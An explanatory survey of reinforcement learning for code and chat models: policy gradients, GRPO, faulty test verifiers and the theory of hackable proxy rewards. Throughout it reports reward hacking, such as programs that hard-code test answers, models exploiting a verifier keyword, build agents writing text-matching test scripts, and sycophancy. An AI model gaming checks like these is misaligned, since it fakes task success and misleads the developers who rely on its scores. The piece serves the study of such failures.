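# Reinforcement learning for code and dialogue: rewards from tests, runtime and conversation quality, and how models game them

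## How a score trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers developed the method on control problems and video games. Since about 2019 they have also applied it to language models, and it is now a standard late stage in training models to write code or hold conversations.

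A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce text, a computer draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the network to predict a huge body of existing text, then usually to imitate sample answers. Someone has to write those answers, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own output. Scoring is often much less work, but the result then depends on the score being right.

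The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at one task, whether a single reply or a long session of editing files and running commands. The record of a rollout is its trajectory. The reward is the number assigned to a rollout, and the verifier is whatever assigns it. An environment is a task together with its files, tools and verifier.

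Suppose the task is to write a Python function that tests whether a whole number is prime. The verifier runs each program on five inputs and checks whether it returns False for 1 and 9, and True for 2, 13 and 97. A program that gets all five right receives a reward of 1, and any other program receives 0.

### From a score to an update

Training changes the policy's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, so as to raise the average reward. There is an obstacle: the usual way to train a network is to calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would change the result, and nobody can do that calculation through a test suite, which only returns pass or fail. The policy gradient gets round it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in a few lines, and the result is

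gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the rollout).

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make this rollout more likely, and the reward sets how far to move. The derivation works because the log-probability of a rollout is a sum of terms for the task, each response from the environment and each token that the policy chose. Only the policy's terms depend on the parameters, so the other terms have zero gradient. The verifier can therefore be anything that returns a number, such as a compiler, a stopwatch, another model or a person, but the update contains no information about why the number was high.

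With raw rewards the updates are noisy, so trainers subtract a baseline, roughly the score to expect on this task. This leaves the average update unchanged and cuts the noise. The reward measured against the baseline is the advantage: positive for a rollout that did better than expected, negative for one that did worse. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy attempts the same task several times and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

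advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Here is a group of four attempts at the prime function.

| Program | Tests passed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every divisor up to the square root | 5 of 5 | 1 | +1.73 |
| The same, but treats 1 as prime | 4 of 5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| The same, but stops one divisor early and calls 9 prime | 4 of 5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Calls every odd number prime | 2 of 5 | 0 | −0.58 |

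The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful program gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The trainer then adjusts the parameters to make the successful program more probable and the failures less probable. Two of the failures were one small fix away from correct, but they get the same −0.58 as the third, which was much further off. Some developers therefore use a pass-rate reward (here 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4) instead of a binary one.

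Every token in a rollout shares the rollout's advantage, so training reinforces the variable names in the first program as much as the loop bound that made it correct. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a weakness when one rollout contains several separable pieces of work, some useful and some useless. Over many tasks, the effects of accidental features should mostly cancel out, while the effects of features that reliably accompany reward accumulate.

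If all four programs fail or all four pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the exact update for right-or-wrong rewards. When k of G attempts succeed, the update is the average direction of the successes minus the average direction of the failures, multiplied by √(k(G − k)) / G, which is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of four, this multiplier is 0.433 with one success, 0.5 with two, and zero with none or four.

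Silent groups are common. A policy that solves a task one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts in a group of eight about 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the same reasoning to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates and calculated that 44% of groups of that size would be silent. Many developers therefore select their training problems in advance, and Lambert describes a common rule of keeping those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. So this kind of training strengthens things the policy already does occasionally. This includes cheating, since a trick that never appears in a rollout cannot be rewarded.

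Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. With the division, a single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. Critics object that this gives extra weight to the hardest and easiest problems, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. Lambert sees a drawback in leaving it out, since a lone success on a very hard problem may be the most useful thing in the batch. Both sides have genuine successes in mind, but a cheat that turns up once in the group, on a problem the policy cannot otherwise solve, also gets 2.65.

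Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it discourages text that the starting model would rarely have produced. *DeepSeekMath* included the penalty, but Lambert reports that many developers later dropped it for long training runs on problems with checkable answers, where they needed more exploration and thought the reward was harder to game.

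### Three rewards for one function

A developer might want the prime function to run fast as well as pass its tests. A program that tries every possible divisor of 1,000,003 performs about a million divisions, while one that stops at the square root performs 999. Both pass the five tests, but a timer can distinguish them. The usual measure is the speedup, the running time of a reference program divided by that of the new one. A timer alone would be a bad verifier, because the fastest function returns False without looking at its input. That function is right for about 92% of the whole numbers below a million, because most of them are not prime. Developers who reward speed therefore need a correctness gate, a rule that gives no credit for speed unless the program is correct.

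Users also ask questions about the code, and a program can't test the model's explanations by running them. Suppose a user asks why the loop can stop at the square root of n. A decent reply is that if n is the product of two numbers, one of them is no larger than the square root, so any divisor above the root has a partner below it that the loop has already tried. Whether that is a good reply depends on who asked, because a beginner may need to see 36 split into 4 × 9, while a professional may want one line.

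Computers can run code, and programmers were writing tests long before language models existed. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) review more than fifty papers going back to 2018 in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, and find that compilation and test results are the natural main reward for tasks where the program can run. For conversation, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither is correct or incorrect, and few people could write a formula for the better one, but most can pick a favourite. Developers therefore collected such choices and used them to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which response people would prefer, to act as the verifier. They trained the models behind ChatGPT this way. Later methods for scoring conversation include judge models, which are language models that grade a reply, often against a written list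 of criteria, and user simulators, which play the user so that a whole conversation can be scored.

The contrast between code and conversation is easy to exaggerate. Masud and colleagues stress that software also has to be secure and readable, and a test suite measures neither unless someone adds checks for them. Parts of a conversation can also be checked. For example, a reply that calls 91 prime is wrong whatever the user thinks of it, because 91 is 7 × 13.

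### When the score and the task come apart

The developer wants a function that works for every number, but the verifier measures its behaviour on only five. That measurement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) formally distinguishes the true reward, which the developer cares about but cannot compute, from the computable reward that training maximises. A speedup on one machine is also a proxy, as is a reward model's estimate of what people would prefer.

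Now consider this program:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n in (2, 13, 97)
```

The solution passes all five tests but wrongly classifies 3 as not prime. When a verifier accepts a wrong solution, the error is called a false positive. No finite set of tests rules out such errors, and Huang and colleagues cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The usual safeguard is to keep some held-out tests hidden from the policy. Here, a held-out test of the number 3 would be enough to catch the error.

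A false negative, the opposite error, occurs when the verifier rejects a correct solution. Suppose the test writer had believed that 91 is prime and added it as a sixth case. Every correct program would then earn 0, and only programs that reproduce the mistake would earn 1.

The program with the stored answers is also an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. In conversation, reward hacking produces replies that score well but serve the user badly. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) applies the term to unnatural or low-quality text that a reward model rates highly. One familiar form is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or useful, as when a model praises a beginner's broken prime function.

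A false positive may be an ordinary bug rather than a hack. A program that tries only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors passes all the tests and is correct for numbers up to 120, but it calls 121 prime because it never tries 11. That might be a shortcut fitted to small test numbers or an ordinary bug, and nobody can tell which from the score. The training procedure doesn't distinguish between them either. If the stored-answers program is in a group with three programs that fail the tests, it gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the correct program in the table. If it is in a group with one correct program and two that fail, both passing programs get +1.

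How much this matters in practice is unsettled. Lambert argues that models are robust to over-optimization, the gaming of a proxy under heavy training, in domains such as mathematics and code, and that this is why most developers use no reward model there. The claim is easier to accept for mathematics than for code. If the verifier checks whether a final answer equals 77, a wrong answer is unlikely to pass. But code can pass a test suite and still fail on inputs the suite doesn't cover, and in many coding environments the policy can also read or edit the files around the tests.

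### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show what must happen when training maximises an imperfect proxy, given certain assumptions, but real training may not meet them. Training experiments are the best evidence about causes, because researchers can train the same starting model under two rewards and compare the results, but they tend to be small. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained models of four to seven billion parameters, far below the largest commercial systems. Each run still involved 768 updates, each on 64 problems with 16 attempts per problem. That is about 786,000 programs, which gave the model many chances to hit on a flaw in a test.

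An audit tests only the verifier. The auditor runs a test suite on programs known to be wrong and counts how many pass, which measures the suite's weaknesses but doesn't show whether a policy would find them. Researchers can also give a trained model a task with an obvious way to cheat and count how often it cheats, though this rarely shows which part of training caused the behavior. Records from real training runs and products have the scale that experiments lack, but there is seldom a comparison run, and the company concerned usually decides what to publish. Trials of remedies test whether a better verifier or a changed training method reduces cheating. Their results are most reliable for the kinds of cheating that researchers already knew to look for, since a policy that loses one way of raising its score may find another.

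## What theory says about rewards that only approximate the goal

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. People now quote Goodhart's law in a shorter form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. Because the law is only a rule of thumb and can't be used to tell a safe proxy from a dangerous one, Skalse and colleagues wanted a mathematical condition for doing so.

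### When a proxy is hackable

The value of a policy, written J, is the total reward it earns on average. Take two reward functions, one true and one a proxy, with values J₁ and J₂. They are hackable on a given set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

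Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because whenever it ranks one set of rooms above another, the owner likes that set at least as much. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

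The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a language model is a stochastic policy, which means it samples its output from a probability distribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank every policy in the same order. (Their abstract gives only the constant case, which is slightly imprecise.) A model can't learn anything from a constant reward, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is hardly an approximation.

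The prime function shows why. Suppose the policy writes a correct program with probability x, the program with stored answers with probability y, and otherwise a program that fails the tests. The true reward averages x, while the test suite's reward averages x + y. If an update lowers x by 0.1 and raises y by 0.2, the test suite's average reward rises by 0.1 and the true average falls by 0.1. Average reward is always a sum of rewards weighted by the probabilities of the outputs. For any two such sums, some shift in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other, unless one is constant or they always rise and fall together. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the gradients of the two values, as a special case of a theory about agents that plan with a faulty model of their surroundings.

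The theorem doesn't hold for some narrower sets of policies. If the policy must always write the same program, the example has only three policies. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0 and their test scores are 1, 1 and 0, so no pair is in reverse order and the test suite is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies in a finite environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that their proof needed but their theorem left out. The condition excludes cases such as a set of only two policies, where a second reward can only rank the two the same way, the opposite way or equally. Keeping only policies that are nearly deterministic, or nearly the best by the proxy, doesn't help, because those sets still contain continuous ranges of mixtures.

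Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover a language model either. Even a network with billions of parameters can't represent every probability distribution over the texts it might write, because there are far more possible texts than parameters. This gives little reassurance, because a reward is hackable if there is even one pair of policies in which the policy with the higher reward does worse on the true goal.

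A hackable reward need not lead to hacking, though. The definition doesn't consider how much the two policies differ in true reward, or whether training would ever move from one to the other. It also counts harmless cases, such as a policy that does something very good but scores poorly on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues give the unlikely example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition should also specify what makes a proxy reasonable and how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. Experiments are needed to measure how often hacking happens. Skalse and colleagues cite one study that found it in five of nine settings with hand-made proxies.

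### What a faulty test does to training

A verifier's error rates allow a more practical calculation. Suppose a test suite passes wrong programs with probability a and fails right ones with probability b. A wrong program then earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − b. If a share s of the policy's programs are right, its average reward is

a(1 − s) + (1 − b)s = a + (1 − a − b)s.

The expected reward rises with s as long as a + b is below 1, so random errors weaken the signal without changing its direction. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, the gap in expected reward between right and wrong programs shrinks from 1 to 0.85. If a + b equals 1, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it exceeds 1, training pushes the policy towards wrong programs. The constant term a has no effect because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

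Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same condition for GRPO. They write J for 1 − a − b (a different J from the value above) and show that, for small updates, the share of wrong programs shrinks when J is positive, stays the same when it is zero and grows when it is negative. On this account, noise that doesn't change the sign of J affects how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. They tested the prediction by training a three-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping test results. The table gives the share of new problems the model solved on its first attempt after 1,410 updates. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

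| a (wrong programs passed) | b (right programs failed) | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results match the prediction, although the runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up. False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J, probably because they leave few correct programs among those rewarded. When only 13% of programs are correct and a is 0.70, about 17% of the rewarded programs are correct. When a is 0, all the rewarded programs are correct, though far fewer are rewarded. Rad and colleagues add that with a KL penalty, noise also lowers the final level of performance, because the pull towards the starting model balances the weakened signal before training has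 eliminated the errors.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in a model with eight billion parameters. They flipped the results of whole groups with probability p, which reverses the sign of every advantage in a flipped group and makes the average advantage 1 − 2p times the true one. Up to p = 0.20, the model stayed within one point of the noise-free run, although the confidence interval at that rate included a loss of nearly three. Flipping individual results at a rate of only 10% lowered performance by two to three points, so the size of the effect depends on how the errors are distributed as well as how many there are.

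Some models are much less tolerant. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which 30% random flips made Llama-3.1-8B collapse, even though J was still 0.4.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

So far a has been the same for every wrong program, but with real tests it varies. The program with stored answers passes its five tests every time, so its a is 1. If a is still 0.10 for ordinary wrong programs and b is 0.05 for right ones, a correct solution earns 0.95 on average and the exploit earns 1.00, so training favours the exploit. The overall false positive rate barely changes, rising from 10% to 10.9% if one wrong program in a hundred is the exploit.

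The difference is much larger on hard tasks. A policy that solves a problem 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.355 from an honest attempt and 1.00 from the exploit.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of verifier errors on sums of decimal numbers, where they knew every right answer and could plant faults in the verifier. The small model Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6% accuracy with an accurate verifier and 82.2% with one that accepted a random half of all wrong answers. But when the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", the model finished at 0.6%, having learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. Accepting any response containing "Certainly" did less damage (64.3%), because a model can open with that word and then do the sum properly. Once every response contains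 the word, though, every reward is the same and learning stops. Random errors sometimes did more harm than they did to Qwen3-1.7B. The larger OLMo3-7B dropped from 93.5% to 80.0% when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

The verifier's overall error rate was a poor guide to how good the trained model would be. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted answers within a fixed margin of the right one. They then removed half of the margin, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. The stricter verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced a worse model, apparently because it pushed all the answers in one direction.

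For a model to learn an exploit, the exploit must also appear in the rollouts and earn more reward than honest attempts. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote the exploit word, "python", and it learned about as well as with an accurate verifier. When the word earned a reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it. When it earned one 80% of the time, Qwen moved toward collapse, then started to recover after about 100 updates. This roughly fits the expected rewards, since the models began with about 20% of sums correct and honest attempts earned more than the exploit only after the models had improved. By the same reasoning, a 50% reward rate should have made the exploit somewhat attractive early on, but the only sign of this was a slight delay.

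Errors in real test suites may be harder to exploit than planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python problems, scoring it with either the original tests, about three per problem, or about a hundred generated ones. After 400 updates, the two versions differed by 0.20 points on held-out problems, and false positives had not become more common. Zhang confirmed that about half of the rewarded false positives were wrong code. The largest category contained 55 wrong programs, all different, with no sign of a shared trick. One possible reason for the small effect is that a fault specific to one problem gives the policy little to reuse on the next. A larger model or a longer run might still find a more general exploit.

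A wrong answer key is another persistent error. For the affected problem, b is 1, and a is 1 for the wrong answer that matches the key, so J is negative for that problem no matter how clean the rest of the data is. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that training on truly wrong answers left models 8–10% worse on mathematics. They also showed that earlier reports of successful learning from entirely wrong answers had relied on data that contained some right ones.

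Gupta and Joshi conclude from the literature that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, as the derivation predicts. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. They also find no analysis like that of Rad and colleagues for errors that a policy can trigger under GRPO. Theory can therefore be used to identify which exploits earn reward, but not to predict how soon a policy will find them.

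### Can a fixed reward last?

A stronger policy should be able to find more exploits. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) makes the stronger claim that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as the policy keeps improving. The team reasons that people often can't state everything they want until a counterexample exposes an omission, so every verifier is a proxy, and training widens the gap between the proxy and what people intended. Citing Skalse and colleagues, the team calls reward hacking inevitable under sustained optimization, and it adds in a footnote that Rice's theorem independently supports the claim. It concludes that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier as the policy improves.

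In one of the team's own runs on software repair tasks, the test pass rate stayed high while the share of fixes made without shortcuts fell sharply late in training. A monitor that penalised shortcuts prevented the fall.

The theoretical support is weaker. Skalse and colleagues proved that a bad pair of policies exists, but wrote that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". By Rice's theorem, from 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. One such property is testing primes correctly. Given any program P, we can build a new program that first runs P and then tests its input for primality. The new program is correct exactly when P eventually stops. A perfect checker for prime-testing programs could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

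But this only rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every possible program. For a particular program, a proof may be easy. The square-root version of the prime function always stops, and because divisors come in pairs, it never misses one. If the inputs come from a finite range and there is a time limit, a computer can try them all, which takes a million runs for the whole numbers below a million. A verifier can also reject any program that comes without a machine-checkable proof. It would reject many correct programs but accept no wrong ones, so a would be 0 and b would be large. The model that Rad and colleagues trained still improved with a at 0 and b at 0.70.

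Rice's theorem applies no matter how capable the policy is, just as it applies to programs by both beginners and experts. It also applies to an automated verifier whether developers update it every week or leave it fixed, so it gives no reason to prefer the updated one.

Taken literally, the Qwen team's thesis is false. If the task is to split a number into two factors greater than 1, multiplying them shows whether the answer is correct, however capable the policy becomes, provided that it can't tamper with the checker. The argument that a checker can miss what people intended is much better. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement but can't certify that the statement captures the intended problem. They cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and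 statements that nobody could prove. Few people could write a specification for "fixes this bug in a way the maintainers would accept", although one for "tests primes correctly" takes a single line.

The thesis also fits language-model verifiers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. The rate of accepting wrong answers, a, rose from 0.32 to 0.83, so the reward would still favor correct answers only if b, the rate of rejecting correct ones, were below 0.17. On the hardest quarter of problems, the verifier rejected 49% of correct answers. A later section covers the related over-optimization of reward models.

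## Training experiments that reward passing tests

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early system for training on test results, gave a program −1.0 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed any test, and +1.0 if it passed them all. A program that failed one test got the same score as one that failed twenty. The system then subtracted a baseline, which was the score of the program the model writes when it always picks the most probable token, so a program that failed a test still ended up with a positive score if the baseline program had crashed. Le, Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller network, called a critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and used its predictions to weight some tokens more heavily than others in the update.

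The trained model had 770 million parameters and solved 2.69% of the problems in APPS, a benchmark of interview and contest problems, on its first attempt. GPT-J, with six billion parameters and no reinforcement learning, solved 1.82%, although the two models differed in more than the reward. *RLTF* (2023) sorted errors more finely, separating those tied to one line, such as an undefined name, from those tied to the whole program, such as exceeding the time limit.

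Many later experiments use simpler scores. In the runs of Li and colleagues, software first extracts the code from the model's reply and places it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with a cap on memory and running time. It then runs every test for the problem and compares each output with the expected one. The time limit is three times the running time of a reference solution, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30. If the reference takes 6 seconds, a program has 18. A correct program that needs 20 seconds fails, so even a plain test reward contains a crude demand for speed. With K tests, the two usual rewards are

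pass-rate reward = (number of tests passed) / K

binary reward = 1 if the program passes all K tests, otherwise 0.

### Turning a bug fix into a verifier

Contest problems come with tests, but for bugs in real software, someone has to build the verifier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *SWE-Universe*. They started from 33.3 million pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, often linked to a report of the bug it fixes. After filtering and building, they had 807,693 environments from 52,960 projects.

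A language model first splits each change into a fix patch, which alters the program, and a test patch, which alters the tests. The system discards changes without tests. It then applies the test patch to the old, buggy code and hands the project to a building agent, a language model that can run commands. The agent installs whatever the project needs and writes a script that runs the relevant tests and reports success or failure. The script must fail before the fix patch is applied and pass afterward. If either result is wrong, the agent revises the script and tries again. These retries raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%. *MEnvAgent* (2026) uses the same before-and-after check, which it calls fail-to-pass.

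The agent can also game this check by writing a script that searches the source file for the text of the fix. Such a script fails before the fix and passes after it without running the program. Chen and colleagues added a step in which a language model inspects each script and rejects those that only match text. In a trial on 320 pull requests, 85.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's attempts produced a script that passed the two-state check, but only 77.8% also passed the inspection. The rate for the team's own builder, trained on successful builds without such shortcuts, fell by about four percentage points, compared with about seven for Claude.

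A script that passes this check has rejected one wrong program, the old code, and accepted one right program, the maintainers' fix, so there is only one sample for each of the verifier's error rates. If the bug was that a prime checker accepted 9, a script that tests only the number 9 would pass the check, and a "fix" that adds a special case for 9 would pass the script. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests don't match the task descriptions, a problem covered in the section on audits.

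During training, the script's result serves as a binary reward. Chen and colleagues removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, then trained it in rollouts of up to 200 turns. Its score on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real bugs in several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%. The peak is slightly inflated because it is the highest point on a curve they measured on the benchmark itself.

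### All or nothing, or partial credit

When no program in a group passes every test, a binary reward gives no signal, so partial credit should help. Li and colleagues tested this by training on 3,521 Python problems from LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench, two collections of contest-style problems, and evaluating on 403 newer ones. They used the same settings for the binary and partial-credit rewards, with no KL penalty. They trained three models with GRPO and one of them also with RLOO (reinforce leave-one-out), which compares the reward of each of the 16 rollouts for a problem with the average of the other 15 and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

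They report the results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes every test. To estimate it, researchers generate a larger number of programs, n, count the c that pass, and calculate the chance that a random k of them include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that all k are failures. If 4 of 16 programs pass, pass@1 is 4/16, or 25%, and pass@4 is 1 − 495/1820, or about 73%. Pass@1 measures how reliably a policy solves problems, while pass@16 measures how many it can solve at all, given 16 attempts.

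| Model and method | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass-rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first under the pass-rate reward, but the run with the binary reward caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO, possibly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which amplifies small differences in pass rate. By the end of training, pass@1 was nearly the same under both rewards in three of the four comparisons, and for Qwen3-4B it was 2.2 points lower with the pass-rate reward. Pass@16 was lower with the pass-rate reward in all four.

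These gaps are small. With GRPO, the DeepSeek model solved 15 test problems only after training on the binary reward and 8 others only after training on the pass-rate reward. If the two rewards worked equally well, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. So the experiment is good evidence that partial credit didn't help, but much weaker evidence that it did harm.

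Li and colleagues also tried two refinements on the same model. Giving more credit for harder tests produced a pass@1 of 40.4%. This weighting imitated a scheme from the company Xiaomi whose details are not public, so the original might do better. Using partial credit for the first 256 of the 768 updates and the binary reward afterwards produced 40.6%, the same score as using the binary reward throughout.

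### Why partial credit can mislead

Li and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the two rewards were almost the same because programs tended to pass all their tests or none. Among groups with any variation in reward, 77.5% contained three or more different pass rates. They concluded that the problem was the direction of the updates.

Suppose a prime checker has to print "yes" or "no", and three of its ten tests are primes. A program that always prints "no" passes seven tests. A program with the right algorithm that prints "True" and "False" instead passes none, although changing those two words would fix it. If the reward is the pass rate and a group contains two programs of each kind, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.35, so GRPO gives the programs that always print "no" an advantage of +1 and the nearly correct ones −1. A binary reward for passing all ten tests gives all four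 programs 0, so the policy doesn't change.

A similar case occurred in the training runs, on a problem that requires computing a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the cells together and then divided, using enormous integers, and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program used a better method but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests, so the first received a higher pass-rate reward.

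To measure the effect, Li and colleagues took 392 problems from early in training on which none of the 16 programs passed every test. They obtained a correct solution to each from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and made one small update using the pass-rate rewards. On average, the update barely changed the probability of the correct solution. The probability clearly rose when they added a reworded correct program to the group. They also made updates from single programs. Within many groups, some of these updates raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled out.

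DeepSeek-R1 then compared each failed program with the correct solution and judged whether it was close or on the wrong track, for example because it used the wrong algorithm or was far too slow. In 225 of the 392 groups (57%), at least one program on the wrong track had a positive advantage while a nearly correct one had a negative advantage. This figure depends heavily on the judge and the rubric. It was between 21.5% and 26.6% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and 21.7% with DeepSeek-R1 and a stricter rubric. The conflict clearly occurs, but nobody has shown how much of the final result it explains, because the test covered only single updates and training involved hundreds.

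### Rewards that never run the program

Running tests takes time, and some code can't run on its own. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards, four of which need no execution:

- **Format** is 1 if software can extract any code from the reply.
- **Syntax** is 1 if the code parses as valid Python.
- **Static checking** is the score from Pylint, a program that looks for undefined names, unreachable code and poor style, divided by 10.
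- **Similarity** measures how closely the code resembles a reference solution in wording and structure.
- **Execution** is the share of tests passed, which makes it a pass-rate reward.

They trained two ordinary models, which write from left to right, and two diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. All four have seven or eight billion parameters. They used GRPO to train the models on 1,438 hard Python problems for up to 719 updates. The table shows the share of problems the models solved on the first attempt in two benchmarks, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench (LCB).

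| Model | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, static | HumanEval, execution | LCB, before | LCB, static | LCB, execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% | 85.4% | 91.5% | 29.7% | 30.0% | 29.1% |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8% | 85.4% | 84.8% | 33.4% | 33.7% | 33.6% |
| DiffuCoder (diffusion) | 65.2% | 67.7% | 59.1% | 13.4% | 15.5% | 12.3% |
| Dream-Coder (diffusion) | 70.1% | 73.8% | 68.3% | 17.4% | 18.9% | 19.9% |

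Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to execution, and better for three of the four models. Running the tests instead roughly doubled the training time of the two ordinary models, but made little difference to the diffusion models, which were already slow.

This seems to conflict with the survey by Masud and colleagues, which recommends execution as the main reward wherever tests can run. They would use similarity and step-by-step rewards only to supplement it, and would reward qualities such as clear reasoning only in programs that already pass. A Pylint score is a poor measure of correctness. For example, Pylint would find almost nothing wrong with the short, tidy prime function that stores its answers. If rewarding tidiness makes models solve more problems, it is probably because they could already solve those problems but were failing some through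 careless mistakes.

But the evidence against the survey's advice is thin. HumanEval has 164 problems, so Seed-Coder's gain from static checking amounts to one problem. Each result comes from one training run. When Ouyang and colleagues trained DiffuCoder on easy or medium problems instead of hard ones, static checking left its LiveCodeBench score at 11.5% and 12.2%, below where it started. Their execution reward also gives partial credit, so they did not compare static checking with the binary reward that did at least as well in Li and colleagues' experiments.

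Some of the other results support the survey. The similarity reward cut DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score from 13.4% to 7.1%, and the syntax reward lowered its score on every benchmark. Combining the format and execution rewards lowered its HumanEval score to 47.6%. Introducing rewards for format, syntax, static checking and execution one at a time, each after the model had mastered the last, brought the score back to 64.6%, just under its starting point.

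### Credit for single steps

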